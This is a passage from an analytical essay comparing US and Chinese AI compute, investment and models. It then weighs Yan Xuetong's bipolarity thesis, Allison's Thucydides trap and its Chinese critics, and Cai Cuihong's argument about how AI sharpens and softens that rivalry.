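| High-end AI compute observed to July 2025 | 74% | 14% | 5.3 to 1 |
| AI compute acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion | 12 to 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 2.7 to 1 |
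| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 to 1 |

The older compute figures come from Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, which puts the European Union's share at 4.8 per cent. China had about three times as much compute as the EU, but the United States had more than five times as much as China, which fits a unipolar order better than a bipolar one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found nearly the same shares, 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, in a dataset of 500 machines. However, Haag's data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Haag considers the Chinese figures unreliable because China conceals much of what it buys and builds.

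The 2026 update comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, in which the research group Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18 per cent, nearly twice China's 10 per cent. Because the method differs from Haag's, the change from 14 to 10 per cent does not prove that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects the United States to keep its lead, but notes that several economies in Asia and the Middle East are planning large expansions.

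China's position looks weaker still when measured by chip ownership. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, a declining share, while five American companies owned more than 70 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent.

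Smuggling is large enough to affect China's share but not to change the result. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Including these would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8 per cent. The top of the estimated range, 1.6 million, would raise it to about 12 per cent. Even then, the five American companies would own almost six times as much.

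Private investment in AI is even more lopsided. The American lead over China grew from 12:1 to 23:1 in a year, according to 2025 figures from Stanford University's AI Index, reported by Quartz. Britain ranked third in 2024, followed by Sweden and Canada, according to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026).

This measure understates Chinese spending because much of that spending comes from the state. Haag cites research which found that local government funds put about $184 billion into Chinese AI companies over a decade, or about $18 billion a year if spread evenly. Adding that to the 2025 figure brings China to about $31 billion and cuts the American lead to about 9 to 1. In 2026, Beijing was also reportedly preparing a five-year, $295 billion programme for AI infrastructure. If that added another $59 billion a year and American investment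 stayed at its 2025 level, the United States would spend a little more than three times as much as China. These estimates are rough because they mix different kinds of spending, but state money evidently accounts for much of the gap, though not all of it.

Only the count of models clearly supports Yan. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), South Korea came third in 2025 with five notable models, while China had six times as many and the United States had less than twice as many as China. Canada, France and Britain had one each. The earlier count, which Fudan University summarizes, was 40 American models to 15 Chinese ones in 2024. Epoch AI, which supplies the data, keeps adding older models to its database, so the two counts don't show that China doubled its output in a year. According to the newer report, releases in fact fell in every major region in 2025.

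The count also gives a small, often-cited model the same weight as the most powerful one in the world. Performance is a better guide, and the two countries' best models performed very similarly in early 2026. In March the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, as Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports, and the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. But that comparison predates the stronger models that Anthropic released in June.

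So the United States is alone in the top class for AI inputs but shares it with China for outputs. Whether inputs or outputs matter more depends on what a country wants to do. One excellent model is enough to publish a breakthrough or give other countries something to download. But the number of copies a country can run depends on its chips. If two countries have equally good models and run them equally efficiently, the one with a seventh of the compute can run roughly a seventh as many copies. As AI takes over more office work, research and military planning, the number of copies should matter more, and so should the unipolar distribution of inputs.

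Yan's own threshold raises a further difficulty. In 2018 he said that the third-ranked state was no longer of the same order of magnitude as the top two. If that means a factor of ten, China's lead over third place is too small in both compute and models. Yan could fairly answer that the EU is 27 states, none of which comes near China alone, and that a pole needs comprehensive power. But if a pole needs comprehensive power, AI is less of a test of bipolarity than his recent writing suggests.

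### If the United States pulls away

If the United States gained a decisive lead in advanced AI and became the only superpower again, this would contradict Yan's premises that two states have the capacity to lead in digital technology and that innovation changes the distribution of power slowly.

The supply of chips makes such a lead possible. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Haag cites local media reports from March 2025 that up to 80 per cent of China's newly built computing resources stood idle.

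China's main advantage is electricity. It has about 3,200 gigawatts of generating capacity to America's 1,293, and in 2024 it added more than 15 times as much as the United States did. This would matter a great deal if American data centres ran short of power before China solved its chip problem, but at present chips are the tighter limit.

Falling far behind in AI would not by itself stop China from being a pole. Yan argued that Japan never became one because it was only an economic power. The same reasoning implies that a state with a huge economy, a large army and nuclear weapons does not stop being a superpower because it falls behind in one technology. The gap in AI would have to shift the balance in other kinds of power as well.

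By Yan's figures, China's GDP was nearly 70 per cent of America's in 2022. If AI then let the American economy grow at 9 per cent a year while China's grew at 4, China's GDP would be about 44 per cent of America's after ten years. If the American economy grew at 14 per cent instead, the figure would be about 28 per cent. Few economists would forecast either American growth rate, but forecasts of what AI could not do have often been wrong. A military breakthrough that made China's nuclear weapons useless would lead to unipolarity more quickly.

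The objection therefore fails as a description of 2026, when Chinese models are only months behind American ones. It is stronger against Yan's twenty-year forecast, because the figures for compute and investment suggest that if either power pulled ahead, it would be the United States.

### If power spreads beyond two states

AI could spread power to other states. Neither superpower can build advanced chips without outside suppliers, which challenges the premise that only the United States and China can lead. Open models are also cheap, so other states may not have to choose between American and Chinese technology.

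The United States and the Soviet Union each built their own nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but neither the United States nor China can yet make the best AI chips without other countries' help. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost every leading AI chip. According to *The Global Microchip Conflict*, from the Indian think tank ORF, Taiwan as a whole makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, Japan supplies roughly 90 per cent of the world's silicon wafers, and Europe controls critical lithography machines. Those machines come from the Dutch company ASML, which has no rival at the leading edge. South Korean companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI counts among the three critical components of AI chips.

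Still, a country does not become a superpower just because it can withhold something a superpower needs. Taiwan could damage the American AI industry by cutting off chip supplies, but it would ruin its own economy, and it depends on American support against China. In practice, the suppliers have mostly used their leverage in cooperation with Washington. The IFP, an American think tank, points out that Huawei cannot make AI chips in large numbers because the United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The American factories that TSMC began operating in 2025 may eventually reduce Taiwan's leverage over the United States.

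This makes alignment, which Wang Jisi stresses, more important than it first appears. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea sold China everything it wanted, China's share of compute could rise quickly and the AI order would look bipolar. While they side with Washington, it looks closer to unipolar. Yan expects American partnerships to loosen by 2035, so the suppliers' choices may matter more than either superpower's inventions in determining whether his forecast comes true. Cai Cuihong argues that this spread of power across the layers of the technology softens the conflict, but it could do so without adding a third pole.

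Cheap open models help a different group of countries. A government that downloads one can keep its data at home and doesn't have to worry that a foreign company will switch the service off. That worry is reasonable, since in June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A month later, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering similar limits on some of China's best AI. The economist Diane Coyle argues that "middle powers" can avoid being forced into either camp, and the European Union, Japan, India, the Gulf states and others are investing in their own "sovereign AI", as Al Majalla reports.

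But they must run these models on chips they cannot make. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates plan to invest more than £100 billion in AI, and both made access to American chips a key subject of their talks with Trump. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues, more hopefully, that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. That seems right, though this is protection against pressure more than an ability to lead.

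Al Majalla compares sovereign AI to the nuclear weapons that Britain, France, China, India, Israel and South Africa built during the Cold War without ending bipolarity. The comparison supports Yan's case for bipolarity. If anything, it overstates the middle powers' strength in AI, since countries can make much of a nuclear arsenal at home but most sovereign AI depends on imported hardware. The comparison is weaker on economics, because a free model good enough for most work could help many economies catch up with the leaders, while nuclear weapons add nothing to a country's income. For now, open models undermine Yan's claim that other states must choose a side in AI, at least for countries willing to use less than the best, but they have not enabled a third state to lead.

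## The Thucydides trap and its Chinese critics

The number of great powers does not settle whether the two largest will fight. On that question, Chinese scholars have mostly argued with Graham Allison, the Harvard political scientist who coined the term "Thucydides trap" in 2012.

### Allison's thesis

Allison explained the idea in a 2015 essay for The Atlantic, reissued as the Belfer Center's *The Thucydides Trap*. Thucydides was an Athenian general who wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta from 431 to 404 BC. He blamed the war on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. In Allison's account, the rising power becomes more confident, more sensitive to slights and more insistent on revising old arrangements. The ruling power, which made those arrangements and watched the newcomer prosper under them, finds the demands ungrateful and threatening. Each side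 gathers allies. A crisis they would normally contain, like the assassination of an archduke in 1914, can then set off reactions that end in a war nobody would have chosen.

For evidence, Allison's team at Harvard searched the past 500 years for cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16, of which 12 ended in war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Germany's rise within Europe since reunification. Portugal and Spain came close to fighting. After Columbus's voyages made Spain a rival for overseas empire, the pope drew a line to divide the new lands, but Portugal rejected it. In 1494 the two countries agreed to move the line west, since neither crown could easily afford a war or wanted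 to risk excommunication.

The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* gives the rules for choosing cases. Scholars have no agreed measure of national power, so the team followed leading histories to decide which power was rising and which was ruling. A power could be dominant in a single region or domain, such as control of the seas. The team counted any conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year as a war.

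The team's set of cases may be biased toward wars, even though the team says it looked for every case rather than a sample. Historians write less about rises that ended peacefully, so a search through their books will tend to find the wars, and the team was still asking readers for missing cases. Adding eight overlooked peaceful cases would lower the share of wars from 75 per cent to 50. Some of the wars are also doubtful examples of the trap. The American political scientist Joseph Nye objects that Germany fought in 1914 partly because it feared a rising Russia.

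Readers of Allison often confuse three claims. The first is that the rivalry is structural, so a rapid shift in power puts both states under stress whoever governs them. The second is that war is likely, or in Allison's words "more likely than not", judging by the historical record. Allison rejects the third claim, that war is unavoidable, because four of the 16 pairs did not fight.

Allison has made these claims hard to distinguish. The sentence he quotes from Thucydides ends with "made war inevitable", and he called his 2017 book *Destined for War*, though the Belfer Center says it was meant to prevent such a future rather than predict it. In an interview with the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (2024), he applied "destined" only to the rivalry. He said the United States and China were destined to be the fiercest competitors of their kind in history, but that a war would be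 suicide for both.

This distinction affects policy, because a government has good reason to try to prevent a war it thinks is likely, but if it thinks war is unavoidable, it only has to decide when to fight.

### Ling and Lv on Athens and Sparta

*Why Are China and the U.S. Not Destined to Fall* (Ling and Lv, 2018) reports that most Chinese scholars think the trap describes US-China relations poorly. The historian Qian Shengdan, for example, considers it inconsistent with the historical facts. Yan Xuetong has instead compared the competition to a football game rather than a boxing match, because neither side needs to knock the other out.

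Ling and Lv, then both at China Foreign Affairs University in Beijing, reread Thucydides and found causes of the Peloponnesian War at three levels: the international system, the states and their alliances, and the attitudes of leaders and citizens. They argue that the United States and China differ from Athens and Sparta at each level.

In the international system, they name two preconditions for the ancient war: rough equality between the rivals and growing panic in Sparta. They find neither today. China's GDP was 60 per cent of America's in 2016, and its income per head was 15 per cent. They borrow from power transition theory the rule that competition intensifies only when the challenger reaches 80 per cent of the leader's power, and they expected the gap to last at least another decade or two. Their military comparison understates their case because it uses spending as a share of GDP,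 which puts China at 59 per cent of the American level. Multiplying those shares by each country's GDP gives about $215 billion for China and $611 billion for the United States, which puts China at 35 per cent.

But the answer depends on what is measured. Allison notes that China's economy had already passed America's in 2014, after adjusting for price differences between the two countries. His thesis also doesn't require the two powers to be equal in every respect, because a rising power can threaten a ruling one in a single region. Ling and Lv's national totals are weak evidence about the balance of power in the western Pacific.

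Their evidence on fear is now out of date. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 50 per cent of Americans counted China's rise among the biggest threats to their country, fewer than chose Islamic State, cyberattacks, economic turmoil or infectious disease. In 2017 half of Americans told Gallup they viewed China favourably. American opinion turned sharply against China over the next few years.

At the state level, Ling and Lv stress that allies, above all Corinth ("Collins" in their English text), helped to drag Athens and Sparta into war. They think America's Asian allies act as a buffer instead. In 2016 China was the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Thailand and the Philippines, which gave all five a reason to want American protection but not a war between America and China. This buffer has since weakened. South Korea later joined American semiconductor partnerships,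 which Yan admits he did not foresee, and this shows that trade with China does not keep an ally neutral.

Ling and Lv also complain that the concept of the trap ignores alliances. This criticism applies to the slogan but not to Allison's 2015 essay, which describes how Corinth drew Sparta into the war.

As for attitudes, they say that Athenians and Spartans came to see war as inevitable and a matter of honour, while people who remember two world wars, Korea and Vietnam want peace. They cite an estimate by RAND, an American research organisation, that a war would cost the United States 5 to 10 per cent of its GDP and China much more. Allison offers a counterexample to this kind of reassurance. In 1910, four years before Britain and Germany went to war, Theodore Roosevelt asked Kaiser Wilhelm whether he would consider a pause in the naval race with Britain. The Kaiser refused, but added that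 war between the two countries was unthinkable because he adored England.

Most of Ling and Lv's critique therefore concerns how likely war is. If the two powers are unequal and not very frightened, Allison's mechanism is weaker, though it could still operate later. Their conclusion that the two countries are "not doomed to war" contradicts only the claim that war is unavoidable, which they acknowledge Allison also rejects.

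One of Ling and Lv's points does address the structural claim that fear of Athenian power caused the war. They ask why, if that were so, Sparta waited until Athens was just as strong. They answer that the balance of power was not enough by itself to cause the war, and that how the two sides treated each other also mattered.

### More worried voices

They cite Shi Yinhong, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, on how a struggle over "strategic space", and especially Athens's harsh treatment of Sparta's allies, led the two into war. Shi's article "Sliding into the Thucydides Trap" appeared in The Paper in March 2018, and its full Chinese title describes the road into the trap as winding and gradual. The commentator Deng Yuwen had been blunter in February 2017, writing in a headline that the chances of China and the United States falling into the trap had greatly increased.

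Both took the likelihood of war more seriously than Ling and Lv did. But governments can stop a gradual slide into war, so this kind of worry does not imply that war is unavoidable. Shi's example is also uncomfortable for Beijing, because Athens, the rising power in the analogy, bullied its rival's allies.

### Globalisation and nuclear weapons

Liu Xiaoyuan, a historian at the University of Virginia, challenges the structural claim more directly in *冷戰終結和全球化悖論* ("The end of the Cold War and the paradox of globalisation"), a 2025 essay for the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century. The essay mentions chips and AI, but its argument does not depend on them.

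Liu holds that the two countries face neither a new cold war nor an unavoidable Thucydides trap, and that their quarrel reflects the much larger paradox of globalisation. Technology and trade have made people everywhere more dependent on one another, but feelings and institutions have lagged far behind, so the same closeness that brings benefits also causes crises. Liu describes the United States and China as strangers drawing closer rather than friends drifting apart, and sees even the trade war and "decoupling" as proof of how entangled they have become.

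If Liu is right, the shifting balance between two states is not the main source of trouble, but that does not make war less likely. Liu observes that new rounds of conflict have often followed great technological advances. Allison reminded his Chinese interviewers that Germany and Britain were each other's most important trading partners before 1914.

Liu's boldest argument is that Japan fought the United States because it had copied the West. This reverses the historian Akira Iriye's view that Japan had modernised so thoroughly by 1941 that no cultural conflict divided the two countries, and that the Pacific War was therefore purely a contest of power. In Liu's account, Japan took colonies as the European powers had, invaded its neighbours to build an independent economic base, and claimed a sphere of influence modelled on America's in the western hemisphere. It followed the logic of the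 security dilemma until it fell into Allison's trap at Pearl Harbor. Liu concludes that China and the United States are more likely to avoid the trap if they remain culturally foreign to each other.

The Belfer Center's cases suggest that cultural differences do not keep rivals from fighting. The Catholic Hapsburgs and the Muslim Ottomans fought repeatedly between 1526 and 1699, while Portugal and Spain kept the peace partly because both answered to the pope.

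Gao Zhikai (2026), a professor at Soochow University and vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, considers it a fallacy to apply Allison's results to two nuclear powers, because all the wars Allison studied were conventional. Gao speaks of an "inevitable peace", since the United States could not defeat China without suffering grave damage itself. Gao also thinks the theory is harmful, because Americans who expect a war and expect China to keep growing stronger may decide that it is better to fight early than late.

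The record partly supports Gao. All 12 wars began before 1945, and the one rivalry on the list between two nuclear superpowers ended without a direct war. But the evidence supports neither "inevitable peace" nor inevitable war. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought a war in 1999 that was large enough to meet Allison's threshold. Deterrence gives leaders a strong reason not to start a war, but it does less to help them control a crisis that has already begun, such as one over Taiwan or after a collision at sea.

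Gao's reasoning also conflicts with Ling and Lv's. They thought war unlikely because China was still much weaker than the United States, while Gao rules it out because the two are now evenly matched. Both can be right only if China went from weakness to parity without the dangerous period that power transition theory predicts in between.

### Xi Jinping's changing usage

In *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap*, Smith and Zhang (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argue that Xi Jinping reversed his position on the phrase. They say Beijing rejected it for years and began to accept it in 2023. The change was less clear-cut than they suggest, because Ling and Lv record Xi saying in January 2014 that everyone needed to work together to avoid the trap.

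In Seattle in September 2015, Xi said that the "so-called Thucydides Trap" did not exist, but added that major countries might create such traps for themselves if they repeatedly miscalculated. In 2022, a government spokesman still maintained that China had never believed in the trap.

In October 2023 Xi told visiting American senators, including Chuck Schumer, that the trap was "not inevitable" and that the planet had room for both countries to prosper. On 14 May 2026, in opening remarks at a summit with Donald Trump in Beijing, Xi asked whether the two countries could "transcend" the trap and create a new model for relations between major powers. *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’* (de Guzman, 2026), in Time magazine, presented this question as a warning.

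On the day Xi visited Washington in September, the People's Daily (2026) released a video presenting "constructive strategic stability", the new official name for the relationship, as a solemn reply to Xi's question. At the White House, Xi said that the trap could be overcome. Gerui Wang's *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (2026) called this the most consequential sentence of the visit. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), Xi attached the conditions that the two armed forces hold regular talks and improve how they prevent crises and communicate during them. In November, at a meeting with the American and Russian presidents in Shenzhen, Xi said that the trap was by no means fate and that the outcome depended on the major countries' choices.

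Xi has consistently rejected the idea that war is unavoidable, but he has moved closer to accepting that the rivalry is structural. In 2015 he recognised only traps that governments create through their own mistakes. The verb in the 2026 question, 跨越, means "to step across", which implies that the trap exists.

### Who has to adjust

Smith and Zhang suspect that Xi came to like the phrase because it puts the burden of restraint on Washington. If the ruling power's fear causes the war, the ruling power must control that fear, and the rising power can keep rising. They quote a Global Times commentator who drew the same lesson, writing that the problem starts when the incumbent fears its challenger. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute calls Xi's use of the phrase "a pre-emptive defence". In this reading, Xi asks questions that have only one acceptable answer and blames Washington in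 advance if it gives another.

Smith and Zhang instead attribute Washington's tariffs, sanctions and export controls to China's behaviour, including economic coercion, espionage and the militarisation of islands in the South China Sea. Many of China's neighbours have the same worries although they have no dominant position to lose, which is good evidence for their view. Their other example, that India is growing faster than China without causing similar alarm, is weaker because India's economy is less than a fifth the size of America's, so Allison would not expect Americans to fear it yet.

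This is an old disagreement. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, the British Foreign Office's chief expert on Germany, considered whether German power or German behaviour was to blame for the growing hostility between the two countries. He decided that it was power, because a Germany with the strongest navy would threaten the British Empire whatever it intended. Allison cites this purely structural argument approvingly. Smith and Zhang reject such reasoning as incomplete and stress Chinese conduct, much as many Chinese writers stress American conduct.

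A Taiwanese official raised a different objection after Xi's visit to Washington, telling the Central News Agency (2026) that the analogy makes no sense for Beijing because Athens, the democracy, lost the war. This is awkward for Chinese propagandists, but it doesn't weaken Allison's argument, since he calls Sparta only the "nominal victor" of a war that ruined both sides.

The best reply to the charge of blame-shifting comes from Allison's own work. He names the rising power's sense of entitlement as a driver alongside the ruling power's fear, and writes that peace took "huge, painful adjustments" by both the challenger and the challenged. His cases don't excuse rising powers either. Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden justified invading Germany in 1630 by accusing the Hapsburgs of trying to contain his country. The theory therefore raises the question of what China will give up as well as what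 the United States will. The phrase "Thucydides trap" is not false just because Beijing finds it useful. Xi's proposal for regular military talks would also bind both sides.

This defends Allison better than it defends Xi. Military talks would demand little of China, and on harder matters Xi has asked more of Washington. In November 2026 Xi told Trump that the United States must act properly on Taiwan to avoid serious upheaval in relations, and Xinhua's Russian-language report (2026) mentions no matching step by China. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the same meeting to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. If that plan commits China to specific restraints, the critics' charge will be much weaker.

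## Cai Cuihong on how AI strengthens and weakens the trap

Allison's Chinese critics have mostly argued from history, trade and nuclear weapons. In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, published in the Chinese journal World Politics Studies, Cai (2025) asks what AI adds. She argues that AI pushes the United States and China toward conflict through four mechanisms and holds them back through four others. She concludes that the trap no longer describes the resulting rivalry well.

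### Empowerment and disruption

Cai uses "empowerment" (赋能) to mean that AI makes states better at what they already do to gain power. Her military example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses machine learning to analyse images. It gradually raised the number of targets identified per hour from about 30 to 80. In the economy, compute has the role that oil and steel once had. Governments can also use predictive models to detect epidemics or social unrest earlier, which helps them keep policy steady in an emergency.

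Disruption (颠覆) changes the setting in which states compete. It becomes harder to tell what counts as war, because a government can use deepfakes and automated hacking to damage a rival's elections or networks without sending soldiers. Companies gain political influence. Palantir, an American data company, won a US Army contract in 2025 worth up to $10 billion, and commercial satellite and cloud companies became deeply involved in the war in Ukraine. Governments also compete more over standards and rules, as the European Union does with its AI Act.

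Cai's examples do not divide neatly into empowerment that strengthens the trap and disruption that weakens it, although in the article's abstract she comes close to saying they do. She treats deepfakes as disruption and also as a new form of warfare. She puts cheap drone swarms under empowerment, although she thinks they let middling states challenge great military powers, which spreads power more widely. Her eight mechanisms are a better guide to whether AI strengthens or weakens the trap.

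### Four mechanisms that strengthen the trap

**Faster shifts in power.** A country that leads in AI can extend its lead, since better models and more compute help it improve its models faster. Gains also spread quickly from software to factories, finance and weapons. Cai therefore thinks that a shift in power that once took decades might take a few years. Her evidence includes Stanford figures showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on major benchmarks shrank from double digits in 2023 to near parity in 2024. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, an August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, she added the newer example of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the frontier despite years of American chip controls, though its developers admitted that it still trailed the best American models.

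These examples do not fit the first half of her argument very well. If a lead in AI makes it easier to extend that lead, the leader should pull away. For China to catch up, something has to work against that, such as published research, copying or open models. The balance between these forces determines whether Washington has reason to fear being overtaken or Beijing has reason to fear being left behind.

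**Opaque systems.** During the Cold War, the superpowers could use satellites and arms control inspections to count each other's warheads and missiles. Much less of a country's AI capability can be counted. No satellite photograph would show that Maven's users were finding 80 targets an hour instead of 30. A government that cannot see what its rival can do may assume the worst and act on that assumption, which alarms the rival in turn. Cai borrows a distinction between three degrees of opacity: users do not know how a system behaves, analysts cannot work out its internal mechanism, or nobody could work it out even in principle.

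These degrees mostly concern how a system works, but governments misjudge each other mostly over what a system can do. The Pentagon can test a Chinese open-weight model without understanding how it works, but it cannot test a model that the Chinese army keeps to itself. Ordinary secrecy therefore explains much of the danger that Cai attributes to the black box. The black box adds its own danger when even the owner of a weapon cannot predict how it will behave in a crisis.

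Cai argues that each side may believe its best chance to act is now, and uses the American controls on advanced chips as an example. Congress's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that the United States could lose its lead within years. China fears that the controls will permanently confine it to second-rate technology. Cai calls this "mirrored fear", in which the ruling power exaggerates the rising power's hostility and the rising power exaggerates the ruling power's wish to suppress it. The more the two disagree about who is gaining, the more likely they are to take aggressive steps and call them defensive.

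Even perfect information about American policy would relieve only some of Beijing's anxiety, because Washington did intend its controls to limit China's most advanced AI.

**Dual-use technology.** Software that recognises objects for a driverless car can also help a drone find a target, and converting it takes little heavy industry. A tool that finds security flaws in software helps defenders repair systems and attackers break into them. A state therefore cannot easily prove that its AI is civilian, and its rival may treat any advance as a military one. *Escaping the Trap* (Cai and Zhang, 2024) had already described both countries speeding up their work on intelligent weapons.

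Cai adds that AI makes striking first more attractive, a problem she calls "AI-enabled first-move instability," using RAND's term. If a cyberattack could disable a country's command system before the shooting starts, waiting becomes dangerous. This looks like the strongest of her four mechanisms, because it could arise between two cautious governments without a shift in power or any hostile intention.

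### Four mechanisms that weaken it

**Interdependence.** An American company may design an AI chip that a Taiwanese factory makes, while Chinese companies refine rare earths, package and test chips, and buy many of the finished products. Cai thinks that cutting these links harms whoever cuts them, which makes a conflict more damaging. After 2022, for example, the US government barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, so Nvidia offered weaker versions. Chinese developers had to work with worse hardware, Nvidia lost sales, and Huawei gained customers for its own Ascend chips.

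Cai also quotes the National Security Commission, which thought that the United States could compete without ending all research collaboration and technology trade with China. She rightly reads this as an official admission of dependence. But in the same passage the commission recommended "targeted" decoupling in critical areas. It wanted to keep the ties that benefited the United States and cut those it considered dangerous, which is a much weaker restraint than Cai suggests.

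**Shared risks.** Neither country can protect itself alone from AI that escapes control or from AI tools that criminals anywhere can use. Cai cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which China, the United States and other governments at a British summit recognised the risks of the most advanced AI. She thinks the two countries signed because an uncontrolled system could harm them both, not because they had come to trust each other.

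On the security dilemma, Cai argues that when a state makes its AI easier to control, its rival feels safer rather than more threatened. This is true of a method for stopping a model from deceiving its operators, but less so of tests for dangerous abilities, because a laboratory that finds its model can write destructive computer viruses also learns that it can use the model as a weapon.

Chinese and American researchers publish papers, attend the same conferences and share code on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. If Alibaba releases the weights of a Qwen model on Hugging Face, American engineers can run it and find out how good it is. Cai believes that such contact makes each country's abilities more visible to the other and gives the two sides a professional language when diplomats are not talking. Open models also make it harder for either government to monopolise a technology.

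But this openness also strengthens the dual-use mechanism. Cai warns that people can quickly turn a civilian open-source model into a weapon, and notes that military research departments can use Meta's Llama models once their weights are public. It is also unclear how an engineer's better understanding would reach the officials who decide whether to go to war.

**Power spread over layers and actors.** Cai divides AI into a base layer of chips and data centres, a layer of models, and a layer of applications, and argues that no country or company leads in all three. Her example of influence at the application layer is TikTok, which came from China and became popular in the United States while China was still far behind in chips. States also compete over ethics, culture and rules, and companies pursue their own aims. Because there are so many separate contests, a state that loses one need not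 see itself as losing the whole rivalry.

But the layers depend on each other. An application needs a model and a model needs chips, so a country that controls the bottom layer can put pressure on everything above it.

Cai also uses the fact that power can shift suddenly to argue both that AI strengthens the trap and that AI weakens it. She says it weakens the trap because sudden shifts undermine the theory's assumption that change is slow and linear. If power moves faster than the theory assumes, the theory may need revision, but the two countries are no safer.

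### Symbiotic rivalry and its sources

Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry" (共生性竞争). States still compete hard, but they share supply chains, risks and technical communities, and their need to keep this common ecosystem stable limits how far they can go. Each can seek an advantage as long as it does not destroy what both rely on.

Cai credits the phrase to a review of the British historian Niall Ferguson's *The Ascent of Money*, which she says appeared in The Economist. The reviewer used it to describe the financial relationship between China and the United States.

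The idea behind it also draws on earlier Chinese writing. Su Changhe's 2016 article "From Relations to Symbiosis" interprets the theory of Chinese great-power diplomacy through culture and institutions, and Cai cites it when she describes ties that the two countries cannot completely cut. Jin Yingzhong wrote in 2014 about the symbiotic nature of international society and connected it with a "community of common destiny for mankind", a slogan Xi Jinping has made central to Chinese diplomacy. Cai cites Jin when she compares the rivals to competitors within one ecosystem rather than two hostile systems.

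She cites each of them in only one footnote, so she draws on their outlook more than on their detailed arguments. Her idea of symbiosis is also less hopeful than Ren Xiao's, since the two powers stay together mainly because separating would be expensive and dangerous.

Much of Cai's case for optimism is older than the AI boom. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Discourse in China-US Relations*, Cai (2016) argued that economic interdependence, shared global problems and ties between the two societies would help to prevent a war. She also thought the internet reduced misjudgment by making governments more transparent. By 2025 she was arguing that AI makes governments harder to understand. The two articles suggest that AI has added more to her worries than to her hopes.

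Cai was also more careful about Allison's argument in her earlier article. In 2016 she acknowledged that Allison did not mean war was inevitable, but in 2025 she treats the trap as a claim that conflict is inevitable. Like Ling and Lv, she therefore refutes a claim that he himself rejects. Refuting it does not show that war has become unlikely. To show that, she would need to know whether the restraining mechanisms are stronger than the dangerous ones.

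### When dependence becomes a weapon

In the section on empowerment, Cai mentions "weaponized interdependence", Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's theory that a state controlling an essential point in a network can cut others off from it. She does not include this among the four mechanisms that strengthen the trap, though it seems to belong there. She repeated the idea in an April 2026 interview with Wu (2026), *AI and New Geopolitics*, adding that governments lose their desire for common rules when chips or data flows are at stake.

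China has such points of its own. In December 2024 it said it would in principle refuse to license exports to the United States of certain goods containing gallium, germanium or antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and other electronics. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Nov. 10)* (2025), it also banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users. The following October, China imposed controls on rare earths, including some items outside its borders. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin (2025) lists these controls in the same week's news as the United States' extension of its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it.

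Both governments then eased their restrictions. In November 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2025) suspended the near-total refusal of licences until 27 November 2026, but kept the clause on military users in force. This partly supports Cai, because each side could hurt the other badly and they settled for a truce. But their dependence on each other did not stop either side from using it as a weapon, and at most limited how long they did so.

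Governments' expectations may determine whether dependence keeps the peace. The American theorist Dale Copeland has argued that trade makes war less likely when states expect it to continue, and more likely when they expect to lose it. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States before 1941. When Washington cut off the supply, Japanese leaders had a reason to fight before their stocks ran out. This kind of dependence creates the closing window that Cai lists among the dangers.

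Cai's advice to Beijing would also weaken the restraint she describes. She recommends that China develop its own chips, models and data systems to reduce the risks of dependence. Each government has good reason to reduce its dependence on the other, but if both succeed, a break between them will harm them less. She would presumably reply that neither can succeed soon, as she says of China's attempt to replace American technology, but that would make interdependence only a temporary protection.

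### Laws that divide the technical community

Cai admits that nationalism can split the community of engineers and researchers. Both governments have since used the law to split it. In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 American universities to audit all their work with institutions on one of its lists of foreign research risks, according to the Shenzhen bulletin (2026). A university that loses a grant over a Chinese co-author will be more reluctant to work with another, even on harmless research.

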